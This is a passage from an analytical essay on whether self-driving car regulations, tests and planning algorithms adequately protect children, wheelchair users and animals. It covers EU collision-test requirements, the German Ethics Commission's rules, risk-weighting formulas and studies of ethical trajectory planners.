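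Another proposal would add children and animals to the guidance's examples of safety-relevant objects, including those "under the vehicle carriage", according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would cover KitKat, the San Francisco cat that went under a Waymo car. The remaining proposal, also described by GlobalAutoRegs, would add animals to the example driving situations used to design tests.

The guidance was still a draft in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. Changing the regulations will take longer, since the working group expects to finish its next proposed amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

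### Who appears in the tests?

Before approving a vehicle, an EU authority must carry out or watch a minimum set of tests. In the collision-avoidance tests, a pedestrian dummy stands in the lane, crosses it at 5 km/h, walks along it and swerves within it. Cyclist dummies ride at 15 km/h. The car also has to avoid objects such as a dustbin, a fallen scooter and a ball. The regulation suggests having a ball present when a pedestrian crosses. None of these tests explicitly includes a child, a wheelchair user or an animal.

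The authority chooses the type of dummy and can ask for extra tests. It may also use test scenarios from Euro NCAP, Europe's programme for rating new cars, as guidance. It could put a child dummy or a wheelchair in front of the car, but it doesn't have to. Two authorities could therefore approve similar cars after quite different tests.

One test may even put small animals at risk. It checks that the car does not brake hard for a "passable object", such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The test is sensible, because needless hard braking can throw passengers about and cause a rear-end crash. But the regulation defines a passable object as one the car can roll over without unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users. A hedgehog fits that definition unless it counts as a road user. The test does not have to include a hedgehog, but if a manufacturer tunes its software to ignore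 small, low objects, the car could easily ignore hedgehogs too.

The 2026 regulation's tests for self-parking cars use the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer specifies the system can detect and react to. The tester puts the object close to the parked car to check whether the car stays still, and then in the car's path, including behind a curve and on a ramp. These are good places to test whether the car misses a toddler. But if a manufacturer specifies a dummy one metre tall, the car can pass every one of these tests without anyone checking whether it detects a child of 80 centimetres, or a taller child crouching over a toy.

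The manufacturer must still prevent collisions with smaller children, because the same regulation requires a self-parking car to avoid hitting any road user or obstacle in its path at speeds of up to 30 km/h. The authority can also add tests. A fixed size in the regulation would be better, though, because a test can't show whom the car misses if the test size is based on what the car can detect.

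The 2026 regulation's clearest requirement about animals concerns those inside the car. A self-parking system that is not meant to carry occupants may operate only when no person or animal is in the vehicle. This prevents the car from driving off with a dog asleep on the back seat and leaving it in a car park. The regulation has no similar clause for a cat under the car, although the duty to avoid obstacles might cover it once the car is moving.

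Night tests may become more common for ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group responsible for that technology met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed that night-time tests with pedestrians were a priority. The research detectors described earlier missed children more often at night than by day, so such tests could do a lot to protect children if some of the dummies are child-sized.

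The Ethics Commission also recommended that companies submit relevant scenarios to a shared catalogue held by a neutral body, which could use them to develop standards and acceptance tests. Adam pushing his wheelchair backwards would be a good entry. One company's cars may encounter someone like him only once in several years, but with a shared catalogue, every company's cars could be tested on that scenario.

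### A minimum standard set at walking pace

The EU regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. That pedestrian speed limit is 1.39 metres per second, just above the average of 1.3 for moving pedestrians in *nuScenes*. A child running at 3 metres per second (10.8 km/h) exceeds it by more than a factor of two.

If the car can no longer avoid hitting someone moving faster than 5 km/h, it may switch to reducing the severity of the collision, provided the manufacturer can show that switching is safer. The general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions still covers the running child, but the firm numerical requirement does not. That requirement may also exclude Adam, who moves faster than most pedestrians. It is also unclear whether a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian here, since the regulation lists the two separately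 elsewhere.

The regulation's own figures suggest that it could demand more. For someone who moves into the car's lane, it requires the car to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

$$t_{\min} = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed relative to the person, $\beta$ is its maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. (Vehicles with standing passengers have different values.) At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this gives

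$$t_{\min} = \frac{13.9}{12} + 0.1 + 0.15 \approx 1.41 \text{ seconds}$$

A child who starts running in plain view 5 metres from the car's path needs 1.67 seconds to reach it. By the regulation's assumptions, the car could stop for her, leaving about a quarter of a second to recognise that she has started to run. At 60 km/h, it would have almost no time for this. A higher limit on pedestrian speed would therefore be realistic at ordinary city speeds.

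This formula applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane, which excludes fast people more often than slow ones. Suppose a van is parked 1.5 metres from the edge of the lane. An adult who walks out from behind it at 1.3 metres per second is visible for 1.15 seconds, so the formula applies to him. It does not apply to the running child, who is visible for only half a second.

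When a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction, the car must reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. This rule protects people least at high speeds, because the impact can still be severe. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a hidden child at 30 km/h, with 36% of its original kinetic energy, and still comply. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car was travelling at about 27 km/h, so the rule would have limited its speed when it hit the girl to about 7 km/h (4.6 mph). Waymo put the impact speed at under 6 mph, which is not precise enough to show whether the car would have complied. Parked cars hide children more easily than adults, so this weaker standard probably applies to a larger share of children's close calls.

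The regulation also requires cars to drive at safe speeds and to anticipate people who may be hidden. An authority could use this to object to a car that drives too fast past a queue outside a school, but it would have to decide for itself what speed is too fast.

The regulation suggests an overall target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, showing this from road experience alone would take 30 million hours without a death, and even that would provide very little evidence about the risk to a small group such as wheelchair users.

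### Bans on weighing one person against another

The Ethics Commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when a car cannot avoid an accident. A car may not hit an old man to spare a child, or the reverse. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

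An EU regulation has imposed a similar ban in all member states since 2022. When a car cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. It also may not put the lives of people inside the car ahead of those outside.

Under these bans, a car may still slow down earlier for a child than for an adult or leave a wheelchair user more room. The Ethics Commission's fifth rule calls for cars to drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and the EU regulation has its clause on vulnerability. A company may also measure its miss rates by group, because the bans concern what the car does when a collision threatens.

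It is less clear how the bans apply to a planner that constantly trades small risks against each other. Suppose a car passes between a frail woman and a young man. If its planner gives more weight to harm to her, the car will move slightly closer to him. This looks like taking vulnerability into account when neither is in real danger, but like the weighting that the EU forbids when the car is about to hit one of them. The regulation does not define the boundary between the two.

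Animals have no such protection. The Ethics Commission's seventh rule requires a car to accept damage to "animals or property" if this prevents injury to a person. The EU regulation likewise gives human life the highest priority. Both apply this ranking where interests conflict, so a car may still wait for a cat on an empty street. But neither requires it to give the cat's safety any minimum weight against a scratched bumper or a few seconds' delay.

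The table lists what the EU regulations and the Ethics Commission's rules require for each party. A dash means that no requirement of that kind names the party.

| Party | Duty to consider | Named in collision tests | Minimum performance | Ban on weighing personal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in general | Yes | Yes | Avoid if crossing in view at up to 5 km/h | Yes |
| Children | For self-parking cars | — | Only as pedestrians | Yes |
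| Wheelchair users | Yes | — | — | Yes |
| Blind people and cane users | — | — | Only as pedestrians | Yes |
| Animals | Listed among things to plan for | — | — | — |

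## Should safety specifications give extra weight to parties a system models badly?

Giving more weight to harm to children or wheelchair users would make a car more careful around those it recognises, but would do little for those it fails to recognise, who need protection most. A safety specification should therefore rely mainly on rules that improve recognition or work without it, and use extra weight sparingly.

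### Four kinds of extra protection

A protective weight makes harm to a particular party count more in the planner's decisions. If harm to a child counts ten times as much as before, the planner will accept longer delays to lower the risk to her.

A minimum standard applies during testing. For example, before releasing its software, a company might have to show that its detector misses no more than 0.2% of any listed group, whatever its average miss rate. The car doesn't need to identify who belongs to which group on the road, because the testers use labelled recordings.

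Caution can also increase with uncertainty, so that a car slows down when its labels for an object keep changing or its sensors disagree. In Tempe, Uber's software had changed its label for Elaine Herzberg twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. If the car had begun braking gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached her at about 17 mph instead of 39. It would also have arrived nearly two seconds later, by which time she might have walked clear.

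This works only if the software registers its uncertainty. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a construction worker dressed in yellow. If the training data contained too few people in yellow, a car might not recognise that he is directing traffic, or even that he is a person, and the software might register no doubt about this.

A cautious default does not depend on the software's uncertainty estimates. Under such a default, a car gives any unidentified metre-tall object at the kerb as much room as it would give a child. A default can also cover people the car has not detected. Outside a school, for instance, the car can be programmed to drive as if a child may be standing behind a queue of cars. In Santa Monica, driving 2 mph slower for that reason might have been enough to avoid the collision.

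The table shows which failures each proposal can address.

| Proposal | Not detected | Wrong label | Wrong forecast | Modelled correctly but given no value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective weight | No | Rarely | Partly, through extra room | Yes |
| Minimum standard | Yes, if the tests include the party | Yes, if the tests check labels | Yes, if the tests check forecasts | Only if it limits injuries as well as misses |
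| Caution that grows with uncertainty | Rarely | If the label is unstable | If the forecasts disagree | No |
| Cautious default | Only where it allows for hidden people | If the label is "unknown" | Partly, through extra room | No |

### When should a car brake for a faint signal?

Suppose the software gives a probability $p$ that a person is in the car's path. Let $F$ be the loss from a needless stop and $M$ the loss from hitting a person. The planner multiplies $M$ by a protective weight $w$. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that a justified stop causes no loss.

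If the car brakes, its expected cost is $(1-p)F$, because the stop is needless only if nobody is there. If it drives on, its expected cost is $p\,w\,M$. It should brake when driving on costs more:

$$p\,w\,M > (1-p)F \quad\text{and so}\quad p > \frac{F}{F + wM}$$

Suppose $F = 1$ and $M = 99$. Hitting someone is far more than 99 times as bad as a short delay, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy. With no extra weight ($w = 1$), the car brakes when the probability is above 1%. With $w = 10$, the threshold falls to 1/991, or about 0.1%.

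The car will now respond to signals a tenth as strong, but it will also make more needless stops. If the probabilities are accurate, signals right at the threshold cause 99 needless stops for every real person when the threshold is 1%, and 999 when it is 0.1%.

Suppose a child is in the road and the software assigns a probability of 0.01% to her being there. The car does not brake with either weight. The weight would have to exceed 101 to make it brake, and the car would then also stop for thousands of shadows and plastic bags. If the child is missing from the world model altogether, $p$ is zero and no weight is large enough to make the car brake.

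A wrong label can also disable the weight. Say the software gives a 0.5% probability that there is a person in the road, and the person is in fact a child. If it labels her correctly and $w = 10$ for children, the car brakes. If it splits the probability into 0.45% for an adult and 0.05% for a child, the expected cost of driving on is

$$0.0045 \times 99 + 0.0005 \times 990 \approx 0.94$$

The expected loss from braking is 0.995, so the car drives on. A cautious default that treats any doubtful pedestrian as a child would make the car brake, because the higher weight would apply to the full 0.5%.

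A weight could also correct a known error, though it would be better to correct the probabilities themselves. If tests showed that the software's probabilities for children were ten times too low on average, a weight of 10 would roughly cancel the error. But the software might give most children a sensible probability and a few almost none, and those few would still go unprotected. An injury is no worse because a machine has trouble recognising the injured person, so that difficulty isn't a moral reason to count the injury for more.

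### Reasons to count some harm for more

Some arguments for extra weight are really arguments for more accurate counting. Suppose an impact at a certain speed kills one healthy adult in 50 but one frail person in ten. The expected number of deaths is five times as high for frail people, even without a protective weight. A planner that uses the same $M$ for both underestimates the harm to the frail person.

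The same goes for people who can't easily step back from a car that edges too close. They are at greater risk at any given distance from the car, and a planner with a good estimate of $p$ would allow for that.

Other arguments are about fairness. A passenger accepts some risk in return for the ride, but a girl on the pavement gets nothing from that trip. It seems wrong to expose her to extra danger to save the passenger ten seconds. This is a good argument for favouring everyone outside the car over the people inside it, but it gives no reason to favour the girl over an adult standing beside her. It is also weaker if the cars make her street safer by replacing drunk drivers.

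Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If this means worse off in life as a whole, applying it to a car would require judging whose lives are going badly, and many wheelchair users would rightly resent being counted among them. It makes more sense to apply the idea to safety alone and improve protection first for whoever the car protects worst. This supports a minimum standard of protection more directly than it supports extra weight for some parties.

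Lower total harm can also hide a transfer of risk to a vulnerable group. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths but that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They accept that this is too specific to be likely, and also quote the researcher Noah Goodall's less extreme example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

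Goodall's vehicle can pass when pedestrian deaths are given extra weight but still fail a minimum standard. If each pedestrian death counts nine times as much as an occupant's, the vehicle passes, because the 100 added pedestrian deaths count as 900, which is less than the 1,000 occupant deaths avoided. It fails only with a weight above ten. A rule that no group may become less safe would reject it however many occupants it saved. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended such a rule in 2020, and also wanted automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities in risk. Koopman and Widen would define safety to include this kind of rule, so that a vehicle must satisfy a set of limits as well as achieve a low total.

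Britain's Law Commission wrote that the first generation of airbags saved many lives but endangered children, older people and small women, because engineers had developed them with adult men in mind. Disability Rights UK, a campaigning charity that quotes the Commission, attributes 291 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to the force of airbags. A minimum standard for small passengers could have revealed the problem, which would not have shown up in a total of lives saved.

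### Equal treatment and the German ban

A large weight is hard to reconcile with counting everyone's life equally. If harm to a child counts ten times as much as harm to a man, the planner will add up to ten units of risk to the man to remove one unit of risk to the child. That could easily cause more injuries overall.

A cautious car mostly loses time. On a quiet street, slowing down past a school queue delays its passengers by a few seconds and barely reduces anyone's safety. A specification could therefore give extra weight to the safety of badly modelled parties only when the planner weighs it against time, fuel or comfort, and count everyone's safety equally when the planner trades one person's risk for another's.

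This approach also seems compatible with the German Ethics Commission's ban on weighing personal features, because the ban concerns unavoidable accidents and doesn't appear to restrict everyday caution.

The point where everyday caution ends is harder to define. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites the Commission's European counterpart, which regards dilemmas as the extreme case of ordinary risk management. If that is right, risk rises smoothly from a parked car to a certain collision, and a planner that uses one formula throughout will still apply its weights in the collision. An engineer would have to switch them off at some point, perhaps as soon as the planner can no longer find a path that keeps everyone's risk below a set limit. A court could still read the ban more broadly, so lawmakers should clarify its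 scope.

Koopman and Widen suggest a rule for the crash itself that needs no weights. Once the car is likely to hurt someone, it may try to reduce the harm but may not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit the rule won't always minimise harm, but it is simple and does not require the car to identify anyone's age or disability.

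### Needless stops and delayed launches

A needless stop can do much more harm than a few seconds' delay. Drivers behind may not expect it. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that other drivers rear-end twice as often as human-driven cars, though nobody ever blames the fleet. They also describe a case, based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding driver and then made an emergency stop in that driver's lane. Several people were hurt. San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, many of which presumably involved a car that had stopped because its software was uncertain.

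These dangers belong in $F$. If they make a needless stop ten times as costly, the threshold with a weight of 10 is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 10 \times 99} = 1\%$$

which is where it was without the weight. So a planner should estimate $F$ for each situation, since stopping on an empty street costs much less than stopping in front of a lorry. It should also slow down early where it can, because easing off for a doubtful shape 60 metres away endangers hardly anyone. A fail-safe stop at the last moment can itself cause a collision, as it did in West Hollywood.

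A strict minimum standard could also lead to more deaths by delaying a system that is safer on average. In the United States, about one person dies for every 74 million miles driven. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year at half that rate would prevent nearly seven deaths a year. Delaying it for a year to improve its detection of wheelchair users would result in about seven more deaths, possibly including a wheelchair user's.

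Koopman and Widen replied that nobody could yet know whether the cars were safer than human drivers, because by their estimate in early 2024, robotaxi companies each claimed only one to three million miles of driving. That argument is much weaker now that Waymo has driven 271 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A minimum standard need not keep a whole fleet off the road. A company could slow its vehicles near schools and hospitals, or keep them off some streets, until its software met the standard there.

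As a condition for launching, a rule that no group may fare worse than with human drivers is better than a rule that requires equal protection for every group. Suppose human drivers on a route injure ten children and ten adults a year, and an automated fleet would injure five children and one adult. The first rule would allow the fleet, while the equal-protection rule would reject it and five more children would be hurt each year. The company should still have to explain why children gain less than adults and what it is doing about it.

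For small groups, regulators would have to check this rule with miss rates, near misses and staged tests, because injuries are too rare.

### Classifying people, and an endless list

To give disabled people extra weight, a car has to identify them. It will sometimes get this wrong, partly because many disabilities are invisible. Moura warns that developers may label people as disabled by guesswork, and that collecting such data makes people easier to discriminate against. The same classification could also lead a car to protect disabled people less, if its collision algorithm took account of health or chance of survival.

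This objection is strong against weights that depend on identity, but much weaker against the other proposals. Testers need labels to check a minimum standard, but they can use recordings of volunteers who consented. A car can slow down because of its own uncertainty, or give an unidentified person extra room, without determining what is different about that person.

The list of groups also has no obvious end. Koopman and Widen's examples of groups that might come to bear more risk include road workers, people with sensory impairments, older people, cyclists and people in distinctive ethnic clothing. People can belong to several groups at once, and ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. A company that tested each combination separately at the usual 5% significance level would find about 51 apparent problems by chance alone.

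A regulator could keep the list short by choosing characteristics that affect the machine's performance, such as being short, moving slowly, changing direction suddenly or being unable to see the car. A toddler and a person crouching to tie a shoe look similar to a detector, so one test might cover much of the problem for both. Cautious defaults would cover people nobody thought to list. Koopman and Widen argue that developers cannot identify every rare hazard before launch, so companies also need a way to add groups when incidents reveal them.

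### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner implements some of these ideas. It generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each poses to each road user. The risk $R_i$ to person $i$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm $H_i$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The planner then rules out paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. In one example, it stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit. Among the remaining paths, it chooses the one with the lowest combined penalty for risk, time and discomfort.

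With $n$ road users, the cost of risk is roughly

$$J = w_B \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-r_i)R_i \;+\; w_E\, \overline{|R_i - R_j|} \;+\; w_M \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

The term with $w_B$ is the average risk. The term with $w_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it favours paths that share the risk more equally. The term with $w_M$ is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, and $\gamma$ scales it down to about the size of the other terms. Minimising this term alone would mean choosing a certain broken leg over a one-in-a-million chance of death.

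The factor $r_i$ runs from 0 to just below 1 and reduces the weight of someone who is responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. This could endanger children, because a six-year-old who runs into the road against the rules would count for less, although few people would hold her responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is more complicated than their model allows, and give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the street to escape a pursuer. A specification could avoid the problem by setting $r_i$ to zero for all pedestrians.

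The planner gives no extra weight to children or disabled people. Its harm model distinguishes people inside vehicles from people outside them, but deliberately ignores age. The model uses each person's mass to estimate how much a collision changes their speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits someone at 50 km/h and they move off together, a 20-kilogram child's speed changes by 49 km/h and a 75-kilogram adult's by 48. The model would therefore predict almost the same harm to both, and would not distinguish a frail person from a healthy one of the same weight. The planner also adds up risks only for the road users it has detected, and its probabilities allow for errors in prediction but not in detection.

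Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some designed to be dangerous. They left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised risk only to the car itself, and a standard planner that ignored risk. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the 100 highest risks to the car were about the same.

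A later version used weights from an online survey of 247 people, about 53% for average risk, 12% for equality and 35% for the worst possible harm. The table gives the total harm from crashes in 2,000 scenarios, with a score of up to 1 for each person hurt. "Everyone" also includes people in other vehicles.

| What the planner minimised | The automated car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
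| No measure of risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Risk to the car itself | 8.97 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixture chosen in the survey | 9.48 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Most of the benefit for pedestrians and cyclists came from counting their risk at all. Minimising average risk, with no principle favouring them, cut the harm to them by more than half compared with the selfish planner. The mixture did only slightly better for them, and with so few crashes the difference may be due to chance.

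Minimising inequality protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it reduced harm to them by 0.7 points while raising harm to everyone else by about 6. That trade is worthwhile only if harm to pedestrians and cyclists counts nearly nine times as much as harm to others. Minimising the worst possible harm is meant to favour the worst-off, but it harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. Because a rule that sounds protective may not protect anyone, regulators should ask for test results as well as principles.

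The simulation is limited because real drivers would often brake for the car and its scenarios were harder than ordinary traffic. More recently, researchers have also studied whose risk a planner should minimise. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, whereas most planning research takes the car's.

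### Should the public choose the weights?

Weights set by public opinion could conflict with the German rules. More than two million people took part in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They tended to favor sparing younger people over older ones, a preference those rules forbid a car to act on.

Moura objects to treating the majority's answer as the fair one, because disabled people are a minority and most voters do not share their risks. A rule that made 90% of people slightly safer and the other 10% much less safe could easily win a vote. Moura adds that people's answers to abstract puzzles differ from what they want in a car they would buy, and that cars can't yet distinguish between people in the ways these puzzles assume.

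Respondents to the survey behind the planner's weights could not favour the young over the old, because the questions did not mention age. The survey described two anonymous people by how likely each was to be injured and how badly, then asked which of two distributions of risk was better. But four-fifths of the respondents were men, most were in their twenties and most were German, so their average answer is a poor guide to the public's view.

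People may also overlook disabled people without meaning to. For *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track where 1,272 people in 26 cities looked when shown pictures of a vehicle whose brakes had failed. Each participant chose which of two people would be sacrificed in 14 scenes, half with an algorithm in control and half with a human driver. The scenes covered wheelchair use and six other characteristics, including age, income and nationality.

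When an algorithm controlled the vehicle, participants looked at the wheelchair scenes for an average of 6.5 seconds, the shortest time for any characteristic. The average for all scenes was 7.0 seconds, and the longest was 7.7 seconds, for income. Participants also gave a fairly small share of that attention to the wheelchair users, although they broadly supported fairness and diversity in the design of these vehicles.

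These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and where people look doesn't necessarily show what they care about. Age also drew little attention, and Ibrahimi and colleagues suggest that people may judge it quickly because they already have firm intuitions. The researchers asked participants what would happen rather than what should happen, and did not assess moral judgments. So the study doesn't show that the public wants less protection for wheelchair users, but it gives some reason to doubt that a general survey would reveal their needs. This is why the researchers want people with reduced mobility on advisory boards.

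Public opinion should help decide how much to slow traffic in return for fewer injuries, because everyone who uses a street has a fair claim to a say. But a majority vote should not decide whether wheelchair users bear extra risk so that others can travel faster. A minimum standard, which wheelchair users should help write, would settle that before the vote.

### How much should an animal count?

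Engineers' definitions of safety differ on whether harm to animals counts. ISO 26262, a widely used standard for vehicle electronics, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, includes the injury or death of an animal among the losses to consider. Koopman and Widen include animals in their proposed definition but allow a very low severity for some losses, so it does not settle how much weight harm to animals should get.

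Immanuel Kant held that we have no duties to animals themselves, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it makes us crueller to people. On that view, a self-driving car should avoid a deer to protect its passengers and a pet to spare its owner grief, but a stray cat would count for almost nothing.

Peter Singer argues that equal suffering matters equally, whatever the species. On this view, a planner could not ignore the pain of a cat with a crushed leg just because it is a cat. A person's death could still be worse than a cat's, because a person may lose more by dying. Others accept that animals matter for their own sake but think the same pain matters less in an animal. Tom Regan argued that many animals have rights. This would support a firm limit on harming them for convenience more than a penalty that saving enough time could offset.

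These views often lead to the same action on the road. Let a needless wait of a few seconds cost 1 unit and a person's death 1,000,000, and suppose a cat counts a thousandth as much as a person. By the same formula as before, a parked car should wait if the chance that a cat is underneath is above

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

Even if a cat counted only a hundred-thousandth as much as a person, the car should wait when the chance is above about 9%. So anyone who gives a cat more than trivial value should want the car to wait when it has recently detected one going under it.

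The answer changes when protecting the animal endangers people. Suppose braking hard in front of a lorry carries an expected harm of 10,000 units, whether or not there is a cat or person ahead. The car should brake for a possible person when the probability is above 1%, but never for a cat if hitting it counts as 1,000 units. This agrees with rules that put people first, and it still gives the cat some protection on an empty street.

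Choosing weights across species is much harder. Scientists are less sure that insects feel anything than that cats do, and a car may hit a great many insects on a summer evening. Any weight on insects large enough to affect the planner could make driving very hard. A specification could reasonably start with mammals and birds, which cars can often detect, and state that it leaves insects out for now.

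Wind farms that use IdentiFlight already give up electricity to protect birds. In the earlier example, the operator accepts 5,000 stops a year to save ten eagles, so it must value avoiding one eagle's death at 500 stops or more. Eagles' legal protection explains this value better than their capacity to suffer, since a hawk could suffer just as much.
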